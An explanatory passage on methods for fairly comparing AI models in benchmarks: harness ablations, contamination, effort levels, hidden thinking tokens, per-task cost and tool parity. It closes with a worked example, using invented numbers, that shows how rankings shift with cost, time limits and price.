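An evaluator first has to decide whether to compare models or whole systems. Comparing models means giving both the same plain prompt, one attempt and no harness. For systems, each side can choose its own harness within a fixed total cost or time. Measuring a harness's contribution requires running each model with and without it. For First Proof, that would mean running Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra each alone and each inside Humanize. If Kimi K3 solved three problems alone and none in Humanize, the harness would be the cause of the drop. If Astra did well in both conditions and Kimi K3 did badly in both, the difference would be due to the models.

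The test problems have to be newer than both models so that neither could have trained on them, which is why MathArena uses new competitions. A proprietary model's release date may not be a reliable cutoff because the developer can update the model later, so unpublished problems are safer.

Evaluators should run each model at several effort levels, including its highest, with a token limit that few answers reach. For every answer, they should record the price, the time and the number of tokens, including thinking tokens that the provider charges for but does not show.

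A model's price per token is a poor guide to its price per task. Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. On Artificial Analysis's general index, it averaged $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. But on AA-Briefcase, which has longer tasks, it averaged $10.57 and 56 minutes per task, among the most expensive results (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its 120,000 output tokens per task cost only $1.80. Most of the remaining $8.77 must have been spent on input, because the model took 83 turns per task and each turn can involve rereading the earlier ones.

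Both models also need the same tools and the same limits on using them. If one service searches the web and the evaluator can't turn that off, the other model should have search too. Evaluators should also check the effect of equal limits, which can hold one model back more than another, as MathArena's first cap on tool calls did.

A report on an open-weight model should name the host, precision, context window and date, and compare the host's score with the developer's own on a test like AIME 2025. For a proprietary model, it should give the version name and the test dates. Running the same small set of problems at the start and end of testing would help catch any change to the model in between.

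An example with invented numbers shows why results must include effort, cost and time. Model P is proprietary, costs $20 per million output tokens and generates 100 tokens a second. Model O is open-weight, and its host charges $4 per million output tokens and delivers 50 tokens a second. Input costs are negligible, and the test is large enough that chance barely affects the scores.

| Model and effort | Tokens per problem | Cost | Minutes | Score |
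|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, low | 5,000 | $0.10 | 0.8 | 60% |
| P, medium | 15,000 | $0.30 | 2.5 | 72% |
| P, high | 40,000 | $0.80 | 6.7 | 80% |
| O, low | 10,000 | $0.04 | 3.3 | 50% |
| O, medium | 25,000 | $0.10 | 8.3 | 64% |
| O, high | 75,000 | $0.30 | 25.0 | 76% |

With the same effort label, P scores higher than O by 10 points at low, 8 at medium and 4 at high, but O scores higher at equal cost. At 10 cents a problem, O at medium scores 64% and P at low scores 60%. At 30 cents, O at high scores 76% and P at medium scores 72%. P at high has the highest score in the table and costs 80 cents a problem.

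A time limit again favours P. If each answer has to arrive within ten minutes, O can't use its highest setting and scores at most 64%, compared with 80% for P.

Suppose P displays only 1,000 of its 15,000 tokens at medium effort. An evaluator who counted only the visible tokens would put the cost at 2 cents instead of 30 and conclude that P is both better and cheaper than O at medium effort.

A price change alone can change the ranking. If P's developer cut its price to $7.50 per million tokens, P's high setting would cost 30 cents and beat O at that budget, 80% to 76%. A ranking by cost is therefore valid only for the prices on the day of the test.
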